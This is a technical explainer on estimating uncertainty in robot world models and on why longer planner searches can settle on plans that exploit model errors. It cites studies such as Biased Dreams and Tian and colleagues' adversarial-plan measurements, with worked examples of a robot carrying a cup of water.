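Engineers can train for both with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model states the true probability. The Brier score is an example. It is $(q - y)^2$, where $q$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For an event that happens 70% of the time, the average penalty is

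$$0.7\,(q-1)^2 + 0.3\,q^2$$

This gives 0.25 for a stated probability of 0.9 and 0.21 for 0.7, which is the minimum. Claiming certainty costs 0.30.

### Models that output one future

DINO-WM, LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC predict a single next state for each action, without a probability. The planner scores that state as if it were certain to occur.

For example, suppose a fast movement takes 2 seconds and spills the water 30% of the time, while a slow one takes 4 seconds and spills it 1% of the time. Suppose also that an engineer considers a spill as bad as a 100-second delay. The most likely outcome of either movement is no spill, so a planner that considers only that outcome picks the fast movement because it takes less time. A planner that also uses the probabilities calculates expected penalties of $2 + 0.3 \times 100 = 32$ seconds for the fast movement and $4 + 0.01 \times 100 = 5$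 seconds for the slow one, so it picks the slow one.

A WAM could generate many different videos of the same task, but a robot normally generates just one. If a perfectly calibrated WAM shows a spill in 30% of its samples, a single sample will show a dry laptop 70% of the time, and nothing in that video will reveal the risk. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) give a similar example from ordinary video generation in *How Confident are Video Models?* When they prompted a model for a video of "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach, it produced Albert Einstein, with nothing to indicate that the output was uncertain.

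### Stated variances

The most direct way to get an uncertainty estimate is to train the model to output one. Many dynamics models predict a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ for the next state. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should be smaller than $\sigma$ and 95% smaller than $2\sigma$. The percentage of errors that actually fall within each range is the *coverage*, and a model is overconfident if its coverage is lower than expected.

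Whether $\sigma$ means anything depends on the training objective. The usual one is the negative log-likelihood, which for a single number $y$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A small $\sigma$ lowers the first term but increases the penalty for errors in the second, and their sum is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a different objective in the released code of RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot. The code draws a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the real state. On average this penalty is

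$$(\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

so the model always does better by making $\sigma$ smaller, whatever the noise in the data. After one step, the predicted $\sigma$ was 1,827 times smaller than the actual error. RWM-U's developers had interpreted the low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness. In a test on artificial data with known noise, the same objective produced a $\sigma$ 22 times too small, while the likelihood objective got the average level right to within 2%.

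RWM-U does not use this variance to train policies, so the mistake may have done little harm there. But a robot that used it as a safety margin would have almost no margin.

### Ensemble disagreement

Even a well-trained variance mainly describes noise, so engineers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among the $M$ networks of an ensemble, as in PETS:

$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert \hat f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a) \rVert^2}$$

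Here $\hat f_i$ is the prediction of network $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average prediction across all networks. In the following invented example, five networks predict how far a cup will tilt.

| Situation | Five predictions (degrees) | Mean | Disagreement | Real tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| A jerk absent from the training data | 2, 4, 5, 9, 15 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 12 |
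| Normal speed, with a worn gripper pad that the camera can't see | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 11 |

Disagreement among the five networks is a useful warning in the second case, but in the third they all lack the same information and so make the same wrong prediction.

A planner can subtract a multiple of $u$ from the predicted reward, so that it avoids plans on which the networks' predictions differ, or it can stop a rollout when $u$ gets too large. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the second method with five prediction heads, which are small networks that share the rest of the model. It also describes a version that uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network ten times with random parts switched off and measures how much the predictions vary.

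### Distance from the training data

Engineers can instead measure how unusual an input is. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If the latent states in the training data have mean $m$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance of a new state $z$ is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m)}$$

The score gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. It needs only one model, but it measures how unusual a latent state is rather than how wrong the prediction is. A new tablecloth can shift the latent state a long way without affecting the cup, while a little more water in the cup may barely shift the latent state even if it changes how the cup moves.

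Vakalis tested a distance of this general kind, both alone and combined in equal parts with ensemble disagreement. The combination was slightly better than disagreement alone on the family of models Vakalis designed it for, but slightly worse on two others, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel. For TD-MPC2, the rank correlation with the real error was 0.776 for disagreement, 0.756 for the combination and 0.521 for distance alone. (A rank correlation of 1 means the score puts the errors in exactly the right order, and 0 means there is no relationship.) For LeWorldModel, the values were 0.417, 0.388 and 0.140.

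In the first family, which predicts DINOv2 features, disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the error when a trained policy chose the actions, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. The second figure is too close to zero to count as a signal. This matters for planners such as CEM, which start by evaluating random action sequences.

### "Biased Dreams"

Disagreement and distance can reveal a faulty rollout only if it looks unfamiliar. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether faulty rollouts look unfamiliar to the world model used in Dreamer and found that they don't always.

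Dreamer's recurrent state space model (RSSM) combines a memory vector with a random part that represents what the model can't predict. Berger and colleagues trained two versions of it on camera images from four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three different bodies. They trained each version five times per task, with different random seeds, for a million environment steps per run. They trained a separate ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, and measured uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagreed.

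The main experiment had the following steps:

1. For each trained model, the researchers generated 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states.
2. They picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones.
3. From each of these states they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps, in which the model received no new images and the policy reacted to the imagined states.
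4. A decoder turned each latent state into positions of the robot's body.
5. They ran the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between the imagined and the real positions.

This gave 500 imagined rollouts per task for each kind of starting point. For comparison, the researchers ran another set in which the model received a new image before every prediction.

From familiar starting points, the error grew over the 50 steps while disagreement stayed low and flat. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement started high and quickly fell to the same low level, but the error kept accumulating. A planner that checked disagreement late in the rollout would have found no sign of this error. When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar starting points stayed accurate, and its initial error from unfamiliar ones shrank.

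Berger and colleagues tracked the imagined states by reducing the latent states to two dimensions and drawing arrows to show how they moved from step to step. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar regions drifted back towards regions that were common in training. The networks' predictions agree there because the networks were trained on many similar states. But the real robot is in a different state, so this agreement doesn't show that the predictions are accurate for the robot.

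In the cup example, a robot trained mostly on half-full cups might start with one filled to the brim. Within a few steps, the imagined cup could turn into a half-full one. All five networks would then correctly predict that a half-full cup doesn't spill.

The familiar regions also seemed to be where the robot did well. Dreamer collects much of its data with a policy that improves during training, so good performance becomes common in the data. Across 5,000 imagined rollouts per task, the predicted rewards were systematically higher than the real ones. When the model received a new image at every step, its reward predictions were accurate. The imagined rollouts were therefore overconfident in both senses, because disagreement understated the error and the predicted rewards were too high. A policy trained on these rollouts could learn to rely on rewards it won't get.

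#### How strong the evidence is

The growing error and the inflated rewards are direct measurements, repeated across tasks and seeds, but the explanation for them is less certain. Berger and colleagues describe their analysis of the drift as qualitative and say readers should treat it as an observation rather than a definitive finding. The arrows come from the best run for each task, and a two-dimensional picture can distort distances between latent states.

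The choice of starting points may also explain some of the fall in disagreement, because a state picked for its extreme score is likely to be followed by less extreme ones. It can't explain the more worrying result, that disagreement stayed flat while the error grew.

Vakalis found something similar in the models that predict DINOv2 features. Predicted states drifted towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the results did not meet all the criteria Vakalis had set in advance for this kind of drift. The drift may therefore affect other models too, though nobody has shown how widespread it is.

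Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how such models learn their latent states. If they are right, a better uncertainty estimate won't be enough, and engineers may have to change the dynamics model itself. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proposes such a change, which attaches to every predicted state a measure of uncertainty that accumulates along the rollout. In the paper's own tests, this measure responded when rollouts drifted, while 17 existing measures barely changed or moved in the wrong direction.

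### Models with low-dimensional states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues accept that ensembles have a good record in models that predict joint angles and speeds directly, without images. When they ran such a model on a simulated running robot from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable, and disagreement among the networks rose along with the error. A state with impossible joint speeds is unlike anything in the training data, so training did not push the networks toward the same prediction.

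Singh's study of RWM-U supports the reply but also limits it. RWM-U uses five prediction heads to predict the body state of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the rank correlation between the heads' disagreement and the prediction error was 0.90. Some of that correlation is easy to achieve because error tends to grow with time, so a simple step counter would also rank it fairly well. But disagreement ranked error better than the counter did at every horizon of eight steps or more.

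However, the disagreement was far too small to serve as $\sigma$. It should have covered 68% of the errors, but it covered 16% after one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. It would have to be 31 times larger to cover 68% over 100 steps, so a robot carrying a cup past a laptop would need a margin of error of 31 mm when the disagreement was 1 mm.

Two design choices contributed to this overconfidence. The five heads share 89% of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how they use the information that the shared part has kept. The released code also averages the five predictions after every step and gives all the heads that average as their next input, which repeatedly brings their predictions back together. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%, still about half of what it should be.

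Multiplying the disagreement by a separate factor for each horizon fixed the 68% range on the released model, but the range that should contain 95% of errors contained only 84% over 100 steps. Large errors, the kind that make a robot knock over a cup, were more common than they would be under a bell curve. On recordings not used in training, this correction worked in only 72 of 180 tests.

The study covers one robot with one gait and includes no policy training. Ranking predictions well may be enough for a penalty that only has to steer a planner away from the worst ones, but a safety margin in millimetres also needs error estimates on the right scale.

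### Confidence for parts of a video

Training five copies of a video model with billions of parameters usually takes too much compute. A less demanding substitute is to generate several videos from one model and measure how much they differ. S-QUBED, the method in *How Confident are Video Models?*, uses a language model to write ten more detailed versions of a prompt and then generates ten videos from each. It attributes variation among the detailed prompts to the vagueness of the request, and counts variation among videos of the same detailed prompt as epistemic uncertainty.

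That second label is debatable for robots, because two videos of a moving cup can differ if the real outcome is random. Measuring variation also fails to detect consistent mistakes. A model that wrongly produced Albert Einstein every time would get a low uncertainty score. S-QUBED needs 100 videos for one score, which makes it far too slow for a robot that has to choose its next movement in a fraction of a second.

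Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, introduced a faster method called C³, which also shows where in the picture the model is likely to be wrong. They started with a model that generates video from a robot's actions and added a smaller network that reads its internal features. For each small element of the compressed video, this network estimates the probability that the error is below a threshold $\varepsilon$:

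$$q = P(|\hat x - x| \le \varepsilon)$$

Here $\hat x$ is the generated value and $x$ is the value in the real recording. Mei and colleagues trained the network with proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, and turned its output into a heatmap over the video. In one clip, the model made a green object suddenly appear in the gripper as the robot tried to pick up a pot. The heatmap marked that area as uncertain, along with regions hidden behind the robot's arm.

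On 83 test recordings from DROID, the expected calibration error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174. The researchers then tested a physical robot arm in a toy kitchen, changing the background, lighting, clutter, target object or the look of the gripper. They recorded ten trajectories for each kind of change, and the expected calibration error was 0.100. This is a good result for inputs unlike the training data, but it comes from 50 trajectories in one setting, and the theoretical guarantee covers only inputs like those in training.

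The confidence estimates were much weaker at identifying individual errors. Ideally, their correlation with the error would be −1, but it was −0.149 on DROID. On BridgeData V2, it was −0.373 for a version with a fixed threshold and −0.172 for one that accepts any threshold. In a separate comparison, the variation among repeated videos did slightly better than C³, with a correlation of 0.42 against −0.36 (the signs differ because variation measures uncertainty and C³ measures confidence), but it required much more computation.

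A model can also seem well calibrated over a whole video when it is less so in the few places where objects touch. Most parts of the generated videos had very small errors, and these dominate the average. A heatmap also doesn't give the probability of a spill, because its estimates are for small patches, and a thin stream of water running towards a keyboard may cover only a few of them.

An engineer can instead train a second network to predict errors in a quantity that matters for the task. *CondUQ* (2026) does this for LeWorldModel on Push-T, keeping LeWorldModel itself frozen. It estimates errors in the predicted position and angle of the block, including how the angle errors develop over five predicted steps. For a cup of water, the quantities would be the cup's tilt and the water's height, and someone would have to measure both in enough real spills to train the second network.

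## Why a longer search can choose a worse plan

A planner can choose a plan whose predicted outcome is too optimistic even if its model's errors average out to zero. It compares thousands of predictions and acts on the one that looks best, which often looks best partly because the model overestimated how well that plan would work.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who choose between investments or projects. Even if every estimate is right on average, someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect the result to fall short of that estimate.

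Suppose each of ten ways to carry a cup of water to a shelf has a real cost of 100 points. The predicted costs have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 85 on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces figures from the original paper showing that, among three equally good options, the best estimate is too favorable by 0.85 standard deviations on average. Among ten, it is too favorable by 1.54.

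For a large number of options $N$, a standard result, which *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) uses in a proof, gives approximately

$$b - \frac{\ln \ln N + 1.38}{2b}, \qquad b = \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

standard deviations. For $N = 300$, the number of plans in one iteration of CEM, this is about 2.9. The best-looking of 300 ways to carry the cup would have a predicted cost of about 71 and a real cost of 100.

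The options don't have to be equally good. Let $c_i$ be the real cost of option $i$ and $\hat c_i$ its predicted cost. If $k$ is the option with the lowest predicted cost and $j$ the one with the lowest real cost, then

$$c_k - \hat c_k \;\ge\; c_j - \hat c_k \;\ge\; c_j - \hat c_j$$

The first step holds because no option has a lower real cost than $j$, and the second because no option has a lower predicted cost than $k$. If the predictions are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the chosen option's real cost is on average at least as high as its predicted cost.

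The effect shrinks when the options differ clearly. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for three options with evenly spaced real values, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the options are equally good, 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The effect also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, choosing the plan with the best prediction adds no further disappointment.

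Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what one expected before seeing it, and to move unreliable estimates further. If the costs of plans have a mean of $m$ and a variance of $\tau^2$, and the prediction error has a variance of $\sigma^2$, the adjusted cost is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}(\hat c - m)$$

when both follow bell curves. Suppose that $m = 10$ and $\tau = 2$. A gentle movement has a predicted cost of 8 with $\sigma = 1$, so its adjusted cost is 8.4. A jerk has a predicted cost of 6, but with $\sigma = 4$ its adjusted cost is 9.2, and the gentle movement is now the better choice. If $\sigma$ were the same for both, the adjustment would make the forecasts more honest but leave their order unchanged. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities should come from. This is a serious problem for world models, because $\sigma$ is the quantity that ensembles and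 stated variances often get wrong.

### When the search follows the errors

If all the plans are equally good, the optimiser's curse makes the forecast too favourable but does not make the robot perform worse. Performance gets worse when the planner gives up a good plan for a bad one with a larger error in its favour. The predicted cost of a plan $a$ is

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) + e(a)$$

where $c(a)$ is the real cost and $e(a)$ is the model's error. For a deterministic model, $e(a)$ is the same every time the planner evaluates the same plan, and it is often similar for similar plans. A search can therefore move towards a favourable error in the same way as it moves towards a good plan.

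CEM can do this quickly. Suppose 3 of its first 300 plans contain a jerk that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless, and these three have the best predicted scores. They make up 1% of the samples but 10% of the 30 elites. If 10% of the next 300 plans then contain the jerk, those 30 plans can fill every elite place. CEM actually samples from a bell curve around the elites, so the proportions won't be this neat, but a rare error can still dominate the search after a few iterations.

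The risk of choosing a worse plan grows as the search converges. Early on, the plans differ a lot in real cost, so the search mostly keeps good ones. Later, most plans have nearly the same predicted cost, and small differences in prediction error decide which ones the search keeps. Tian and colleagues measured this by taking 50 candidate plans from a single iteration and executing them in a simulator. On Wall, a navigation task with a door between two rooms, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the real cost at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20.

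A model's accuracy over all plans is a poor guide to how well it will work with CEM. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that a rank correlation covers every candidate, while CEM acts only on those with low predicted costs. It therefore also checks how many of the plans in the best tenth by predicted cost are also in the best tenth by actual cost.

### Executing the plan after every iteration

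Most benchmarks run a search to the end and then report whether the robot reached the goal, often after several rounds of replanning. This can hide a good plan that the search found and then lost. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian and colleagues instead executed CEM's current plan after each of its 30 iterations, starting from the same state each time. They used the released versions of DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, each with its usual search settings.

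On the 148 Wall problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the real cost rose after iteration 11. The researchers measured the real cost by encoding the frame that the simulator reached. Success fell much less with LeWorldModel, from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where an arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

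Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from image classifiers. If a computer adjusts an image until a classifier is confident that it shows a cat, the result may look nothing like a cat. A planner's search adjusts plans in a similar way, so it can produce an adversarial plan without an attacker.

A planner's *adversarial rate* is the fraction of the problems it solves at some iteration that it fails with its final plan. The researchers measured this rate in thirteen settings, including some with MPPI, the planner that uses weighted averages, and some with JEPA-WM, a third world model. *What drives success in physical planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025) introduced JEPA-WM and reports that it outperforms DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC.

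| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% |
| LeWorldModel, Cube | CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% |
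| LeWorldModel, Push-T | CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T | CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% |

In seven of the 13 settings, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. On Wall with DINO-WM, CEM found a working plan for 82% of the problems during the search but ended with one for only 39%.

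The adversarial rate somewhat exaggerates the harm done by a longer search, because a problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans works, and one may work by luck. But luck does not explain the Wall result, since success was again 56% when Tian and colleagues used separate problems to choose when to stop the search. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where they could compare the predicted costs of the earlier and final plans, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

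The test needs no retraining, and Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough to tell whether a planner needs repair. That is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot, 50 problems with 30 iterations each would take 1,500 trials, and someone would have to reset the scene after each one.

### Adversarial plans look normal to the model

One possible remedy is to reject suspicious plans after the planner finishes. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such plans on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. They measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing plan is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

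| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other out-of-distribution scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Best score based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

None of these is good enough to decide whether a robot should carry out a plan. The first three use only the predicted states, and the search has already selected plans whose predicted states look like success. On Cube, 95% of the adversarial plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as a real frame. On Wall, all but one did. As in *Biased Dreams*, the predicted future looked familiar but differed from the real one.

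### The faulty labels behind the Wall result

Tian and colleagues traced the high adversarial rate on Wall to a mistake in the training data. The images show the agent moving two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. DINO-WM learned both rates. Its error on held-out data was normal because those data contained the same mistake. But it underestimated by half how much an action changes the agent's position, so CEM chose actions that were too large.

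Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82% and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. Training for the same time on the original labels barely helped, reaching 42% success on 50 problems, compared with 84% for the corrected labels.

The most dramatic example therefore comes mainly from a data error rather than an unavoidable weakness of learned dynamics. Four of the seven settings with high rates use Wall, and the error may have affected all four. It can't explain the results on Cube and Reacher, which are different tasks. Robot data can contain similar errors. For example, if the software that recorded an arm's movements used the wrong scale for one joint, a model could fit the recordings well and still make the arm move a cup too far.

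A lower prediction error also does not always mean fewer adversarial plans. On TwoRoom, Tian and colleagues recalculated some of LeWorldModel's internal averages, which cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

### Clipping and early stopping

Tian and colleagues compared several remedies on the same problems. The table gives the success rate of the final plan in per cent, without replanning. They tested the ensemble penalty and the corrected labels only on Wall.

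| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 300 plans for 30 iterations | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| CEM, 300 plans for 60 iterations | 28 | 64 | 75 |
| CEM, 900 plans for 30 iterations | 45 | 59 | 76 |
| Action clipping | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Early stopping | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Ensemble penalty | 61 | – | – |
| Check on single actions, as in ACID | 64 | 71 | 78 |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 |
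| Model trained on corrected labels | 82 | – | – |

*Action clipping* limits every action to the range in the training data. It works best when the planner exploits unusually large actions, as on Wall, where it lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside this range, and the rate stayed at 16%. There, the planner combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicted wrongly. Similarly, an arm could spill a cup of water without moving unusually fast, by rocking it gently in time with the sloshing. Clipping can also exclude useful actions. On TwoRoom, it reduced the adversarial rate from 7% to 1%, but overall success fell by 7 percentage points.

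*Early stopping* ends the search at a fixed iteration that worked well on other problems. It is simple and saves computing time, but the best iteration to stop at differs between problems. On Wall, the best fixed stopping point solved 56% of problems, while a planner that stopped at the best iteration for each problem would have solved 82%.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns only from existing recordings, has the same problem. The policy can't try its actions in the real world to correct the model, so training may teach it to rely on the model's mistakes. The usual solution is to be pessimistic about anything the recordings don't cover.

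MOPO, which Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the predicted reward $\hat r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets how much the error counts. If the penalty is always at least as large as the harm the error can do to the total reward, the penalised total is a lower bound on the reward the robot will actually collect, so choosing the policy with the highest penalised total guarantees at least that much reward. In practice, MOPO bases $u$ on the largest variance that any network in its ensemble predicts, which is not guaranteed to be large enough.

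The choice of $\lambda$ also affects which plan is chosen. Suppose a gentle movement of the cup has a predicted reward of −4 and an uncertainty of 0.2, while a jerk has a predicted reward of −2 and an uncertainty of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the gentle movement scores −4.2 and the jerk scores −5, so the planner chooses the gentle movement. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are −4.1 and −3.5, so it chooses the jerk. A very large $\lambda$ would exclude the jerk, but it would also exclude any safe movement missing from the recordings.

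MOReL, another method from 2020, ends an imagined rollout with a large negative reward when the networks in its ensemble disagree about a state and action by more than a set threshold. PETS has no explicit penalty, but it spreads its rollouts over the networks and averages the results, so a plan scores well only if several networks predict a high reward for it. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the networks share. If five networks made independent errors of equal size, though, it would cut the standard deviation of the error by a factor of $\sqrt 5$. The highest-scoring of 300 equally good plans would then be overrated by about 1.3 of the original standard deviations instead of 2.9.

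In their ensemble test, Tian and colleagues penalised disagreement among five versions of DINO-WM's dynamics model. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 61%, still well below the rate with the round-trip check. One possible reason is that the networks had all learned the same faulty positions and disagreed mainly about the unusually large actions. The test covers one task with an unusual fault, so it is weak evidence of how ensembles would do elsewhere. Ensembles also need more computation, since engineers have to train several dynamics models and run all of them for every plan.

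### Training on the planner's own trajectories

Another approach is to train the model further on the results of the planner's own plans. Agrawal and colleagues tried this to close what they call the *train-test gap*: a model learns to predict the next state in expert recordings, but the planner uses it to search for actions. They measured the effect of this gap as the real cost of a plan minus its predicted cost,

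$$\Delta = C_{\text{real}} - C_{\text{model}}$$

On 50 unseen trajectories from PointMaze, a simulated maze, this difference grew throughout gradient-based planning but stayed close to zero for CEM. Gradient descent can follow the slope of an error, whereas CEM has to sample the error by chance before it can move towards it.

The table compares further training of DINO-WM on the planner's own trajectories to *adversarial training*, the paper's method of slightly changing the recordings to increase the model's error. Each figure is the percentage of 50 problems solved with replanning.

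| Task | Gradient-based planning | After training on planner trajectories | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |

Training on planner trajectories helped in the maze but made no difference on the other two tasks, and it did not reduce $\Delta$. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone won't make gradient-based planning work, and that the cost has to be smooth enough to search. That conclusion may be too strong, because they made only one training pass over at most 6,000 new trajectories. A planner can find new errors after each round of training, so several rounds might have helped more.

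These figures can't be compared directly with results for the other remedies, because Tian and colleagues did not test either kind of training. The evidence for adversarial training is also mostly about gradient-based planning, and it doesn't show whether CEM would lose fewer problems with a model trained this way.

### The round-trip check

A plan contains more information than an adversarial image because it pairs the robot's planned actions with the states the model predicts will follow. A planner can therefore check whether the two fit together. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) proposes doing this with an inverse-dynamics model, which infers the actions from the predicted states. The planner adds a penalty to the plan's cost if the inferred actions differ from the planned ones. ACID improved planning with four world models on six tasks, including moving rigid and soft objects, and matched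 the accuracy of ordinary planning with much less computation.

In the *round-trip check* by Tian and colleagues, the inverse-dynamics model infers the sum of the actions in a block instead of each action. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. For example, an arm can move a cup 10 cm to the right in five steps of 2 cm, or in one step of 6 cm and four of 1 cm. If only the total movement affects the next state, no network can recover the individual steps from the two states. On TwoRoom, a network that inferred the sum reached an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 is a perfect prediction), while one that inferred single actions scored −0.04, no better than guessing their average.

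The check therefore compares sums. For a plan of $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t) \rVert^2$$

where $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$, and $g$ is the sum that a small network infers from the predicted states before and after it. The planner then ranks plans by

$$\tilde c(a) = \hat c(a) + \beta\, \frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(r)}\, r(a)$$

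The two standard deviations $\sigma$, which the planner calculates over the plans in the current iteration, put the cost and the mismatch on the same scale. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the mismatch counts.

Suppose one plan moves the cup 10 cm in a block, but the predicted states show a movement of only 6 cm. Its mismatch is $(6 - 10)^2 = 16$. A second plan moves the cup 6 cm and the predicted states show 5.8 cm, so its mismatch is 0.04. If the predicted costs are 1 for the first plan and 3 for the second, the planner chooses the second once the total weight on the mismatch is above $2/15.96$, or about 0.13. The check can work without reliably identifying bad plans, as long as it penalises them more than good ones by enough to outweigh the error in the predicted costs.

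On Wall, the check lowered CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. With the check, CEM succeeded 76% of the time, close to the 82% for the model with corrected labels, and nobody had to find or fix the labels. Selection also depended less on errors. At iteration 20, 80% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the real cost, compared with 44% without the check. The extra network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and it increased planning time by 0.2% and 3.1%, respectively.

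The comparison with ACID is less conclusive. Tian and colleagues used ACID's target and reported weights with their own network, and tested this version on models that predict blocks of actions. For a model that predicts a new state after every action, the two methods have the same target.

Other researchers use the same idea during training. *AD-WM* (2026) trains the dynamics model so that a second network can recover the action from its predictions, which encourages predictions that depend on the action. *FICReg* trains an inverse-dynamics model on real transitions, freezes it and uses it to check the dynamics model's predictions during training. Neither method needs an extra penalty in the search, but a planner may still find the remaining errors.

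### Where the check does not help

The round-trip check raised the success rate in all seven settings with a high adversarial rate, and the gain was significant in five of them. In the other six settings there was no significant gain, and success fell in most of them.

| Setting with a low adversarial rate | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T, CEM | 82% | 81% |
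| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom, CEM | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRoom, MPPI | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM, Push-T, CEM | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM, Push-T, CEM | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 100% | 92% |

When the search mostly ends in good plans, the penalty has few bad plans to correct and can steer the planner away from some of the good ones. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and not applying the penalty to planners that already work well. Across their settings, the gain from the check rose with that rate (rank correlation 0.85).

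The check also depends on whether the sum of the actions summarizes the movement well. On Reacher, where the planner sets the torques of an arm's joints, the sum of five torques is a poor summary. Success rose only from 37% to 41%, although the adversarial rate was 47%.

A similar problem arises when a robot moves a cup of water. Moving the cup 10 cm smoothly or jerkily gives the same sum, so the check can't tell the two motions apart, even though one may spill the water and the other may not. If the latent state leaves out the water, a plan that spills it can still be perfectly consistent with its own prediction. The check shows whether the planned actions fit the predicted movement of the arm and cup, not whether the prediction includes everything that matters.

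### The case for CEM and longer searches

Agrawal and colleagues describe CEM as more robust to model error than gradient descent, and their measurements on PointMaze support this. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost none of the 50 problems it solved on PointMaze, but on Wall, with the same type of world model, it lost more than half. CEM's robustness therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

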